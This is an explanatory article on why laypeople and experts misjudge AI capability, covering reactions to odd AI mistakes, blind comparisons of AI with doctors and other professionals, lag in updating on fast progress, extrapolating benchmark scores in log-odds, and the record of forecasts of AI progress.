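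The researchers showed 905 parents and expecting parents three good answers from Dewey, followed by two useless ones. About half of the parents saw useless answers that were understandable mistakes, and the rest saw strange ones. Other parents had rated the two kinds as equally useless. The strange mistakes lowered people's estimates of Dewey's accuracy 80% more than the understandable ones did. They also reduced the share who chose a link to the chatbot from 49% to 39%, and the share who went on to use it from 3.3% to 1.3%. The difference in use is only about 15 people against 6, so the changes in beliefs and link choices are much stronger evidence.

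Dreyfuss and Raux don't claim that projection is irrational. Most users know little about how a chatbot works, so the way people make mistakes may be the best guide they have. A chatbot's strange mistake could also be a bad sign if it reveals a fault that will recur in many other conversations. But most of Dewey's answers were very useful, so people who took a strange mistake as a sign of low quality were misled.

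Anthis and colleagues expected to find the same effect with their diagrams, but they didn't. The average bid was 23 cents among people who had seen the AI fail on simple diagrams and 25 cents among those who had seen it fail on complex ones, not a significant difference. In a survey, failures on simple diagrams did lower people's expectations of AI slightly more. An analysis the researchers had not planned in advance suggested that such failures might matter more to people who rarely read or watch anything about AI.

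People may accept an unusual pattern of errors if it is clear enough. Unlike a person, a calculator is superb at arithmetic and can't do anything else, but people rely on it because they know exactly what it can do. In the diagram experiment, all the failures were on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams, so the pattern was fairly easy to learn. Dewey's mistakes had no obvious pattern. This difference could explain why the two experiments had conflicting results, but neither tested it directly.

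### Impressive successes mislead people too

Projection can also make people overrate an AI. If an AI solves a problem that most people can't, someone who judges it as they would a person will assume it can solve easier ones too. In Dreyfuss and Raux's mathematics experiment, this effect was larger than the effect of failures on easy problems. Their results imply that success on a very hard problem raised people's expectations by about 13 percentage points more than success on a very easy one.

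This leads people to use AI for too many tasks. In another experiment, participants assigned 60 problems, one at a time, to either a person or an AI and saw whether each answer was right. The best strategy was to use the AI only for the hard problems, since people did better on the easy ones. Some participants worked with an AI that had a name, Morgan, and a human-like logo, while others worked with one the researchers called a "black box". At the end, 34% of those who had worked with Morgan chose the AI for both easy and hard problems, compared with 15% of those who had worked with the black box. The best strategy was more common with the black box (73% against 55%). These figures come from only 117 people. In an earlier sample of 309, the researchers also found that fewer people overused the black box, but did not find that more of them chose the best strategy.

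Dreyfuss and Raux's theory predicts that someone who projects completely will use AI either for everything or for nothing. As AI improves, this projection leads them first to underrate it and adopt it too late, then to overrate it and use it even for tasks that people still do better.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied these inferences across many more subjects. They asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 judgments on questions from 79 sets of tasks, including law, literature and logical puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one didn't change people's expectations about the other. When it did, a fairly small language model could learn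 to predict the change.

Vafa and colleagues give an example in which a more capable model produces worse results. One model can answer only arithmetic questions. Another can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable calculus. A user who sees the second model succeed at multivariable calculus may trust it with all three subjects. If she asks equal numbers of questions about each, a third of its answers will be wrong. The weaker model would make no mistakes, because she would use it only for arithmetic.

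Research on real models suggests that larger models fit people's expectations better when mistakes do little harm. But when mistakes do serious harm, models such as GPT-4 can do worse than smaller ones on the questions people choose to give them, because people become overconfident after a few good answers. According to MIT's *Large language models don’t behave like people*, a mismatch between a model and people's expectations can also make users underconfident.

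### How uneven AI performance is

Projection misleads people more when an AI's strengths differ more from a person's. Researchers call this unevenness the "jagged frontier". Dreyfuss and Raux give the example of ChatGPT, which passed an MBA course at the Wharton business school but couldn't count the letter "r" in "strawberry". Anthis and colleagues still described AI as jagged in April 2026, noting that AI systems can speak dozens of languages and summarise vast amounts of text but can fail on a reworded riddle.

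These examples don't measure how uneven the newest models are, and famous blunders by old models are poor evidence about new ones. If strong systems become less uneven and stop making elementary errors, such an error becomes better evidence that a system is weak, and the right ratio may rise from 4 towards the human figure of 20. An expert who treats a silly mistake as a serious warning would then be closer to the truth.

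Elementary errors can also matter for their own sake. If 90% of a job is easy cases, a system that fails a fifth of them will get 18% of the whole job wrong, even if it is perfect on the hard ones. Someone who rejects the system for that job may be right.

### From laypeople to experts

Almost all of this evidence comes from laypeople. In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, the people playing admissions officers were laboratory participants with an average age in the early twenties, and those making airline forecasts were online workers. Vafa and colleagues also recruited people online, as did Anthis and colleagues. The parents in the Dewey experiment had some relevant experience, but they were not paediatricians. The claim that an obvious mistake makes experts underrate an AI is therefore mostly an inference.

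The evidence about experts is limited and mixed. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 1986 study by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, in which people who knew more about a subject relied less on a statistical rule and did worse as a result. Dreyfuss and Raux cite a 2023 study by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which highly trained consultants became less productive with GPT-4 when they misjudged whether it could do a task. Neither finding shows how experts react to an elementary error.

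Experts notice more errors than laypeople, but this should normally make their estimates of a system's accuracy better. Suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 answers right. A layperson who notices 2 of the 10 errors will think it is right 98% of the time, while an expert who notices 9 will think it is right 91% of the time. The expert will seem harsh to the layperson, but her estimate is much closer to the truth. To underrate the system, she would have to infer more from the errors than their number justifies.

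A radiologist might give an obvious mistake too much weight because she knows which errors are elementary. A layperson who hears that an AI missed a fracture doesn't know whether the fracture was faint or obvious, and may treat the mistake as only mild evidence against the AI. The radiologist can see that a first-year trainee would have caught it. If she then judges the AI as she would judge a trainee, she may use a ratio of 20 where 4 would be right. Her knowledge would then make her less accurate than the layperson.

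She may also be reluctant to credit a system that could replace her. Participants in the MBA studies were more likely to bet on the model over a stranger's predictions than over their own. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that people may be more averse to an algorithm that threatens to replace their own forecasts, though they caution that this evidence comes from comparing separate experiments.

But expertise also helps people recognise difficult successes. A mathematician can tell a brilliant proof from a routine one, which a layperson may be unable to do. If she assumes that what is harder for people is also harder for an AI, seeing it produce a brilliant proof may lead her to trust it too much with routine algebra. An expert who has tried an AI on hundreds of problems may not need that assumption, because she can learn from experience where it fails.

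## Whether AI is compared with perfection or with ordinary professionals

An expert who knows exactly how often a system fails still has to compare it with something before she can say whether it is good. Suppose again that a system reads 80 of 100 X-rays correctly, while the average specialist gets 72, the best specialist 90, a rushed specialist 65, and a general doctor in a town with no specialist 55.

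| Comparison | Errors in 100 X-rays | The system's 20 errors are |
|---|---|---|
| Perfection | 0 | 20 too many |
| The best specialist | 10 | twice as many |
| The average specialist | 28 | 29% fewer |
| A specialist short of time | 35 | 43% fewer |
| A general doctor, where there is no specialist | 45 | 56% fewer |

Two radiologists could agree on every number in this table and still disagree about whether the system is good, without either of them underrating it.

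The right comparison depends on the decision. A hospital whose best specialist reads every scan would lose accuracy if it replaced her with the system, but a town with no specialist would gain a lot by using it. For a hospital that wants a second reader, the total of 80 matters less than how many of its radiologists' mistakes the system would catch.

Experts are more likely to compare a machine with an unrealistically good colleague than to demand perfection from it. People sometimes accuse experts of demanding perfection, but the doctors whom Teach and Shortliffe surveyed did not.

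### How often professionals are wrong

Measuring a profession's error rate requires giving many of its members the same cases, with known answers. Ordinary work hardly ever provides this. Doctors, for example, see different patients and get little feedback. *How the UK public views the use of diagnostic decision aids* notes that physicians may fail to recognise that a case is hard when it looks routine, and may think their own error rate is too low to justify using a diagnostic aid. Doctors also have little reason to go back and check for mistakes on cases that seemed easy.

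Measured error rates can be high. In the Leeds trial, doctors' first diagnoses were wrong more than half the time before the program arrived. Rates also vary widely within a profession. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and to 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with a suggested diagnosis, and two of the eight suggestions were wrong. Only 13% of the radiologists diagnosed all eight correctly, and 3% got half or fewer right. Among the other doctors, 4% got all eight right and 28% got half or fewer.

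These figures are not error rates for daily practice, because the researchers included X-rays that exploit known blind spots, and the suggestions affected the answers. A doctor who accepted every suggestion would have got six right. The figures still show how hard it is to give a single score for "a radiologist". A small sample makes this nearly impossible. In *AgentClinic*, a test built on simulated conversations with patients, three physicians averaged 54%, plus or minus 28.5 points.

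### The same advice under two labels

Gaube and colleagues designed their X-ray study to test whether doctors judge identical advice differently when they think it comes from a machine. Human experts wrote all the advice. About half the participants read that it came from "CHEST-AI", a deep-learning model, and the rest that it came from Dr S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. The researchers described both as having a record on par with experts in the field.

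Radiologists rated the advice 0.53 points higher, on a scale from 1 to 7, when they thought it came from Dr Johnson. They rated wrong advice about 1 point lower than right advice, so the label mattered about half as much as the advice's correctness. Among the other doctors, the label made a 0.22-point difference, which was not statistically significant.

The data don't establish that expertise makes people more averse to AI. The two effects differ by 0.31 points, and their standard errors of 0.15 and 0.16 give the difference a standard error of √(0.15² + 0.16²) = 0.22. The gap is therefore about 1.4 standard errors and could easily be due to chance.

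The rating also measured more than the quality of the advice, because two of its four questions were about how much the doctor trusted the source and whether she would consult it again. A radiologist might prefer to consult a person because she can ask him follow-up questions, even if she thinks the AI is equally accurate. The label had no significant effect on either group's diagnoses. Radiologists rated the AI's advice lower but followed it about as much, including when it was wrong, and 28% of them misdiagnosed both of the X-rays that came with wrong suggestions.

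A follow-up found no aversion to AI advice. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) tested 222 physicians on X-rays from the same set, this time with only correct advice. The AI label changed the quality ratings by 0.03 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The results don't support the abstract's statement that physicians rated AI advice higher. But radiologists were 0.32 points more confident in their own diagnosis when they thought an AI had advised them.

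The results may differ because the radiologists in the first study saw the adviser make mistakes and those in the second did not. If so, the first result would be another case of people judging a machine harshly after seeing it err. But neither study tested this explanation, and in the first study the label did not affect ratings of wrong advice significantly more than ratings of right advice.

Laypeople show a modest effect of the same kind. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, 1,050 people rated medical advice labelled as coming from a human, an AI, or a human with AI help. They rated it more reliable (d = 0.28) and more empathic (d = 0.27) with the human label than with the AI label, but no easier to understand. They rated advice with the combined label about as low as advice with the AI label.

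Professionals, too, sometimes mark work down because it is labeled as AI-generated, but the effect is small, doesn't always appear, and may not change what they do. It is much too small to explain why someone would rate a system far below the average specialist when it is far better.

### What it means to match an expert

Evaluators can avoid the problem of labels by hiding them, as the researchers who tested MYCIN did in 1979. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is a much broader blind comparison, in which professionals judge an AI's work against a human professional's. Its tasks come from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own kind of work. The AI is therefore compared with an experienced practitioner, which is a higher standard than the average worker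 but far lower than perfection.

By that standard, the best models of 2025 were approaching the quality of the experts' work, and scores had been rising roughly linearly. Stronger models have since replaced them. Patwardhan and colleagues also found that models did better when they had more context, reasoned for longer, or had better supporting software. A lawyer who tests a model with a one-line request may therefore describe the result accurately and still underrate what the model can do.

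Scores from head-to-head comparisons are easy to misread. If an AI's work is as good as a professional's, graders should prefer it half the time, so a win rate of 45% means near parity, although it would be a failing mark in an exam. Disagreement between graders also pulls the win rate towards 50%. Suppose each grader picks the better of two pieces of work 80% of the time. Two graders will then agree on

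0.8² + 0.2² = 68%

of the comparisons, if their mistakes are independent. An AI whose work is truly better on 30% of the tasks will win

0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 38%

and one whose work is better on 80% of them will win 68%. Noisy grading therefore flatters an AI that is behind the experts and hides part of its lead once it is ahead.

### Microsoft's diagnostic system and the doctors it beat

Microsoft's MAI-DxO, the subject of an October 2026 paper in *Science*, shows how much the choice of human comparison can matter. It uses a language model to play a panel of five doctors, including one who ranks the possible diagnoses and one who argues against the favourite. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, an earlier version of the study, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulations. A doctor or an AI starts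 with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests until ready to commit to a diagnosis.

A second language model holds the case file and reveals only what the doctor or AI asks for. A third scores the final diagnosis against the published one on a five-point scale, where 4 or 5 counts as correct. When physicians checked 112 of these gradings, they disagreed with only five, and thought four of those were too strict.

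In the 2025 version, physicians with a median of 12 years' experience got 20% of the cases right. Medical Economics reported that they had to work without textbooks, colleagues or AI tools. Few doctors would tackle a baffling case that way. The *Science* paper partly addressed this objection by also testing doctors with references. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO got 83% right, compared with 22% for physicians without references and 36% for physicians with textbooks and online sources. The references therefore closed 23% of the 61-point gap.

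The doctors in both versions were generalists working alone, but a hospital would call in specialists for cases like these. Microsoft did not test teams of specialists. In the test of INTERNIST-1 on older cases from the same journal, the invited experts named 81% of the major diagnoses, which hints at how well specialists might do. Those experts worked on different cases and didn't have to decide which tests to order, so 81% and 83% are not directly comparable. Still, a specialist has good reason to ask which doctors were tested when told that AI is "more than twice as accurate as doctors".

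A second objection is that simulated cases differ from practice. Nobody has to examine a frightened patient or notice that he is limping. When someone orders a test that the real patient never had, the model with the case file makes up a plausible result. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its responses flagged only eight as possibly inappropriate and found none that gave away the diagnosis, but the made-up results are still guesses. Journals also choose cases that are instructive, so the set has few patients with nothing much wrong and can't show how often the system would diagnose a healthy person with a rare disease. The models might have been trained on the older cases, so Nori and colleagues held back the 56 most recent ones as a separate test.

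Two other results weaken this objection. On a set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%, so its lead doesn't depend on unusual cases. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes an earlier study in *Science* that used actual cases from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The researchers compared an OpenAI reasoning model with doctors at three points between arrival and admission, and the model matched and often outperformed the doctors.

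Those patients had already been treated, so the study still doesn't show what would happen if the AI had a part in their care. The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that Microsoft plans more research at the same hospital, where researchers will test how well MAI-DxO can triage people in the emergency waiting room. A doctor would be right to say that nobody has yet shown that the system improves patients' health, but there is strong evidence against the claim that it is worse at diagnosis than a typical generalist.

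### When the more accurate system does more harm

The best argument in a sceptical expert's defence is that accuracy counts all errors equally. On the five-point scale used to grade MAI-DxO's diagnoses, a 3 means the right type of disease with a major error and a 1 means a diagnosis that would probably lead to harmful care, but both count as wrong.

Suppose a radiologist and an AI read the same 1,000 scans. A mild error leads to an unnecessary follow-up scan, and a severe one is a missed cancer, which we judge to be 100 times as bad.

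| Reader | Correct | Mild errors | Severe errors | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 900 | 98 | 2 | 98 + 2 × 100 = 298 |
| AI | 940 | 54 | 6 | 54 + 6 × 100 = 654 |

The AI is more accurate (94% against 90%) but does more than twice as much harm. If a severe error is k times as bad as a mild one, the AI does more harm whenever

54 + 6k > 98 + 2k

which means whenever k is above 11. A radiologist who rejects this AI may know perfectly well that it makes fewer mistakes than she does.

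But her argument depends on the two numbers in the "severe" column, and she is unlikely to know either from experience. This AI would have a 55% chance (0.994^100) of making no severe errors in a trial of 100 scans. To be 95% confident that its rate is no higher than the radiologist's 2 in 1,000, a hospital would need about 1,500 scans without a severe error. She would also need an honest count of her own severe errors. If the AI missed two cancers and the radiologist six, the same reasoning would favour the AI even if it were less accurate overall.

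The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) still reported jagged AI performance in February. This is one reason to worry about severe errors in AI particularly, because doctors who work with an AI may not think to check for mistakes that no doctor would make.

Errors that occur together are another reason to hold machines to a higher standard. If two radiologists independently miss 10% of cancers each, both will miss only 1%. Two copies of the same AI may miss the same 10%, in which case the second reading adds nothing. A fault in a program that a thousand hospitals use can harm patients in all of them before anyone notices. The errors may also exceed what a health service can handle, for example if it has to treat forty missed infections in a week instead of the usual one.

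But human errors aren't independent either. In Gaube and colleagues' first study, wrong advice was especially damaging on two X-rays where the problem was behind the heart or at the top of a lung, where doctors often overlook disease. If two radiologists each miss 10% of cancers, the second will therefore catch fewer than nine in ten of the first one's misses. And once someone finds a fault in a program, its developer can correct it everywhere, but no one can quickly retrain every radiologist. An AI that makes different mistakes from people may be most useful as a second reader. If the AI and the radiologist each miss 10% of cancers, and their misses are independent, together they will miss 1%.

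A higher standard for machines is therefore reasonable when their errors are worse, harder to catch or more likely to coincide, but it is harder to justify when an expert would accept a new colleague with the same record, including the severe errors. It can also do harm where the alternative to the AI is worse. Suppose the general doctor in the town with no specialist would make 160 mild errors and 10 severe ones on the same 1,000 scans, for an expected harm of 1,160. The AI's expected harm is 654, so using it there would nearly halve the harm, even though the radiologist was right to keep it out of her own department.

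## How judgment falls behind a system that keeps improving

An expert can count an AI's errors fairly, compare it with the right people, and still underrate it because it keeps improving. Her experience may be out of date, or she may project the latest results forward on the wrong scale.

### Outdated experience

Suppose a radiologist reconsiders her opinion of AI every three months, but only partly catches up each time. Let g be the amount by which AI improves between revisions, and k the fraction of the gap that she closes. If she was G behind after her last revision, she is G + g behind just before the next one and (1 − k)(G + g) behind just after it. The gap stops changing when

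G = (1 − k)(G + g)

kG = (1 − k)g

G = g(1 − k)/k

To put numbers on this, we need a scale on which AI improves steadily. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from over three dozen tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 on the index, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year over the previous two years.

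The system improves by 3.5 points a quarter. If the radiologist revises her estimate every quarter and closes 30% of the gap each time, the gap left after each revision settles at 3.5 × 0.7 / 0.3 = 8.2 points, or 7 months of progress. Just before each revision, her estimate is 10 months behind.

Eight points is about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI released seven months later, in March 2026. On FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, GPT-5 got 29% right, according to Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025). Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest, or about 50% overall. A mathematician who still judged AI by GPT-5 that March would have underrated the best AI by about 20 percentage points, even if she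 was exactly right about GPT-5.

The formula also suggests that experts underrate systems by more when the systems improve faster. Before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the best score on the index rose by only 6 points a year. At that rate, the same radiologist would have been 3.5 points behind instead of 8.2. Her estimates would be 7 months out of date in both cases, because her lag in time, (1 − k)/k quarters, doesn't depend on the rate of progress.

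The 30% figure is just an illustration. A judge can reasonably move only part of the way towards each new impression, because a few good answers may be luck. Even Epoch's estimate for GPT-5.5 Pro has a 90% confidence interval from 159 to 165, which is wider than a quarter's progress. The radiologist's mistake is to expect no improvement between one impression and the next.

### Which version the expert knows

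Even an expert who uses AI every day may know only a weaker model. GPT-5.5 Instant, which OpenAI released in May 2026, scored 144 on the index, while GPT-5.5 Pro, released twelve days earlier, scored 162. The best models had reached 144 in early 2025, so someone who knew only GPT-5.5 Instant was more than a year behind the best available.

There is little direct evidence on which versions experts have used. About 60% of the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment had worked with AI tools before, but that figure doesn't show how good or how recent the tools were. Epoch AI's *AI in math* provides rough evidence for mathematicians. The share of mathematics preprints that acknowledged using AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Some authors use AI without saying so, and a preprint posted in August may describe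 work from the spring. Still, the figures suggest that many mathematicians had only recently started using AI in their research and many others had not started.

There is better evidence that forecasters sometimes work from outdated figures. In the survey of 421 people about AI progress in 2025, respondents also forecast the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. They were given a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which included an OpenAI figure from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the correct figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was $16 billion, 3.4 times the starting figure. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given $21.8 billion. The true figure was $30.4 billion, so the outdated starting figure could explain about 40% of the shortfall.

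But an outdated starting point doesn't always make a forecast too low. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, some forecasters based their forecasts on a score of 55% when o3 had already reached 72%, yet the median forecast was 7 points too high.

### Publication delay

Experts who learn about AI from journals may be reading about systems that newer ones overtook long ago, and they would be badly misled if they took the reported scores as current. Agarwal and colleagues' paper is from 2026, but the AI they tested dates from 2019. Dreyfuss and Raux's 2025 paper describes experiments with GPT-3.5 as it was in August 2023. A version from that June scores 113 on Epoch's index, 30 points below the best model available at the start of 2025.

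Publication delay adds to the lag from slow updating. If our radiologist learned about AI only from papers, and the systems in them were a year old by the time she read about them, she would be 7 + 12 = 19 months behind, or about 22 points on the index. Even if she accepted every new result immediately (k = 1), she would still be 12 months behind.

A reader can partly correct for this by checking when the researchers ran the test and how much the best models have improved since. The correction is rough because AI improves more in some fields than in others. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on a version of the index for mathematics but 164 on one for software engineering.

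### Why test scores follow an S-curve

An expert with current information can still forecast too low if she extends a test score in a straight line. Scores tend to follow an S-curve, because most tests have a few easy problems, many of middling difficulty and a few very hard ones. A weak system can solve only the easy ones, so its score rises slowly at first. The score rises quickly once the system starts solving the middling problems, then slows because only the hardest are left and no score can exceed 100%.

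Log-odds straighten out this curve. If p is the share of problems a system solves, then

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

The log-odds of a score are 0 at 50%, −3.9 at 2% and +3.9 at 98%. If a system improves steadily, its log-odds on a test should rise in roughly a straight line, though this isn't guaranteed.

Todd describes making this mistake himself. In August 2025, he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. He was more optimistic than most of his forecasting panel, but AI reached about 40% by the end of 2025. He writes that he hadn't fully appreciated that going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, not 10% to 12%. In log-odds, those three steps are 0.71, 0.81 and 0.20.

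The same lag in experience causes the most underrating in the middle of the S-curve, where scores are rising fastest. GPT-5's 29% and GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% are 0.9 apart in log-odds. Someone whose estimate is always 0.9 behind would say 2% when the true score is 5%, 29% when it is 50%, and 86% when it is 94%.

### Extrapolating FrontierMath

FrontierMath shows how much the choice of scale can matter. The best score was 2% at the end of 2024 and 41% a year later. On a straight line, that is 39 points a year, so nine more months would add 29 points and take the score to 70% by September 2026. In log-odds, the score rose from −3.89 to −0.36, or by 3.53. Nine more months would take it to

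−0.36 + 0.75 × 3.53 = 2.28

which is a score of 91%. The actual score was 94%, according to Todd.

However, o3 had already scored 24% in December 2024. A forecaster who used that as the starting point would have seen much slower progress during 2025:

| Score at the end of 2024 | Straight-line forecast for September 2026 | Log-odds forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 70% | 91% |
| 24% | 54% | 56% |

Changing the starting point moves the log-odds forecast by 35 percentage points, more than changing the scale moves either forecast. Using log-odds doesn't correct for a starting point that makes progress look too slow.

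The 24% was not directly comparable with the later score. OpenAI ran its own test of o3 on 180 problems, whereas Epoch's later tests used 290. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may also have used more computing power or better supporting software. Even GPT-5, a newer model, got only 25% in Epoch's standard test. It got 29% when Epoch let it use ten times as much text per problem. Epoch made that higher limit standard in November 2025, before the 41% score. A forecaster should start from a score measured in the same way as the latest one. If there isn't one, she should try each plausible starting point and report the range.

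### A different test behind the final score

The log-odds forecast of 91% also looks more accurate than it should, because the 94% score comes from a different version of the test. In June 2026, Epoch released a second version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. GPT-5.4 Pro had scored about 50% on the old version in March. From a starting score of 2%, the straight line gives 48% for that date and log-odds give 56%, so the straight line was slightly closer. Some of the later jump to 94% may have come from fixes to the test rather than progress in AI.

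Errors in a test can lower the highest score a model can get, since a correct answer to a flawed problem may be marked wrong. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that models had together solved 57% of the problems at least once, and guessed that repeated attempts by the same models would level off below 70%. It assumed that 10% of the problems were flawed, which it considered cautious, but the test's second version corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems in the main set, or 43%.

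If models had been unable to get credit for any of those 128 flawed problems, the highest possible score on the old test would have been 57%. The scores of 24% and 41% would then be 42% and 72% of the sound problems, and extending them in log-odds gives 87% by September 2026 instead of 56%. This assumption is extreme, because models can sometimes get credit for a flawed problem, but it shows that the forecast from 24% may have failed largely because of flaws in the test.

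### When the lag disappears or reverses

An expert can avoid lagging if she allows for progress she hasn't seen. Suppose the radiologist raises her estimate by e each quarter before comparing it with new evidence. The gap then settles at

G = (g − e)(1 − k)/k

which is zero if she expects the right amount of progress (e = g). In early 2025, it wasn't clear whether the faster trend since the first reasoning models would last, and Todd often forecast something halfway between it and the slower one. Halfway between 6 and 14 points a year is 10, or 2.5 a quarter. A radiologist who assumed that would be only 2.3 points behind, or 2 months, even if she closed just 30% of the remaining gap each time.

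Her lag would also fade if AI stopped improving. If she expected no progress, her gap of 8.2 points would shrink to 2 within a year. But if she had come to expect 3.5 points a quarter and kept adding them after a plateau began, she would end up overrating AI by 8.2 points. If progress instead fell back to 6 points a year and she still added 3.5 a quarter, she would end up overrating it by 4.7 points.

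A saturated test, on which the best systems get nearly everything right, can hide how far an expert's judgment lags behind AI progress. Once AI scores 94% on FrontierMath, an expert who guesses 90% is off by only 4 points, even if she greatly underestimates what AI can do with harder problems.

Knowing about S-curves can also lead people to extrapolate too steeply. Some forecasters who overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified argued that scores usually climb quickly once they reach the steep part of the curve. Epoch AI reports that this reasoning led them to forecast scores close to the test's likely ceiling of about 90%, but the score reached only 81%.

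Progress is especially hard to extrapolate from scores near zero. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI models 68 mathematics problems that were unsolved in August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the others solved none. Solving one more would have raised Astra's log-odds by 0.42, slightly more than an increase from 50% to 60% would. A forecaster who relied on that score alone could easily expect much too little progress or much too much.

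## How forecasts of AI progress compare with what happened

If experts have an outdated picture of AI, or extrapolate its progress on the wrong scale, their forecasts should be too low. Since 2022, several projects have recorded forecasts by AI researchers, superforecasters and the public, and many of the forecast events have now happened. Most groups expected too little progress, though one came close. There is much less evidence about people who forecast AI progress in their own line of work.

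### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and domain experts made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers.

On four of these questions, AI did better than most participants had expected. Three were about scores on the tests MATH (competition problems for school students), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was about the International Mathematical Olympiad. The "domain experts" on these questions were specialists in AI rather than, for example, mathematicians. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what AI achieved.

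| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

It is tempting to multiply these probabilities. If the outcomes were independent, someone with the experts' views would have given all four together a chance of

0.214 × 0.25 × 0.435 × 0.086 = 0.2%

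and someone with the superforecasters' views a chance of only 0.003%. Misses that unlikely would be strong evidence of a standing bias, meaning a tendency to expect too little of AI whatever the circumstances. But all four outcomes depended on how fast language models improved. Suppose AI could win olympiad gold only in a world where it had also reached the other three scores. The chance of all four is then just the chance of the gold medal, which is 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters. The right figure is somewhere between these extremes. One unlucky guess about language models could therefore explain most of the experts' errors, though the superforecasters' errors are harder to excuse.

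The participants expected too much progress on climate technology, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median domain expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and domain experts 0.60 million.

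The AI and climate specialists both expected more progress in their fields than the superforecasters did, which made the AI specialists more accurate than the superforecasters and the climate specialists less accurate. The AI specialists may have done better partly because they knew more about AI, and partly because specialists tend to expect a lot from their own field.

Over all 38 questions, these differences nearly cancelled out. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, according to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

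Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. Like the formulas that matched or beat clinicians, these rules did well without any knowledge of the subject. Many of the questions also suited the rules, because they concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the trend rule.

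### Surveys of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. More than 1,000 of them responded in December 2024, and the report came out in September 2026. According to Todd, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, until about 2054. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and people had solved one by the time of the survey.

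AI solved another problem in the month the report came out. Willison (2026) describes how an unreleased OpenAI model resolved the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that on November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof came 28 years earlier than the median estimate.

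A gap of 28 years makes the error look larger than it may have been in terms of probability. Suppose a researcher thought that AI was equally likely to solve such a problem in any year until it did, with an even chance of success within 30 years. The probability she gave to success within the first 21 months (1.75 years) would be

1 − 0.5^(1.75/30) = 4%

This forecast is bad but not absurd. Even Todd, who expected faster progress than most, gave AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by December 2027.

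The results of these surveys also depend on wording. In *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, researchers gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. When the question was about the full automation of labour, meaning every occupation, the date for a 50% chance was 2116. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so it is hard to believe both dates. An expert could seem far too cautious or fairly bold depending on which question she was asked.

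The dates also depend on how analysts process the answers. Respondents gave a few pairs of years and probabilities (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). Analysts then had to fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, and both steps require judgment. These choices could shift a median by some years, but probably not from 2026 to 2054.

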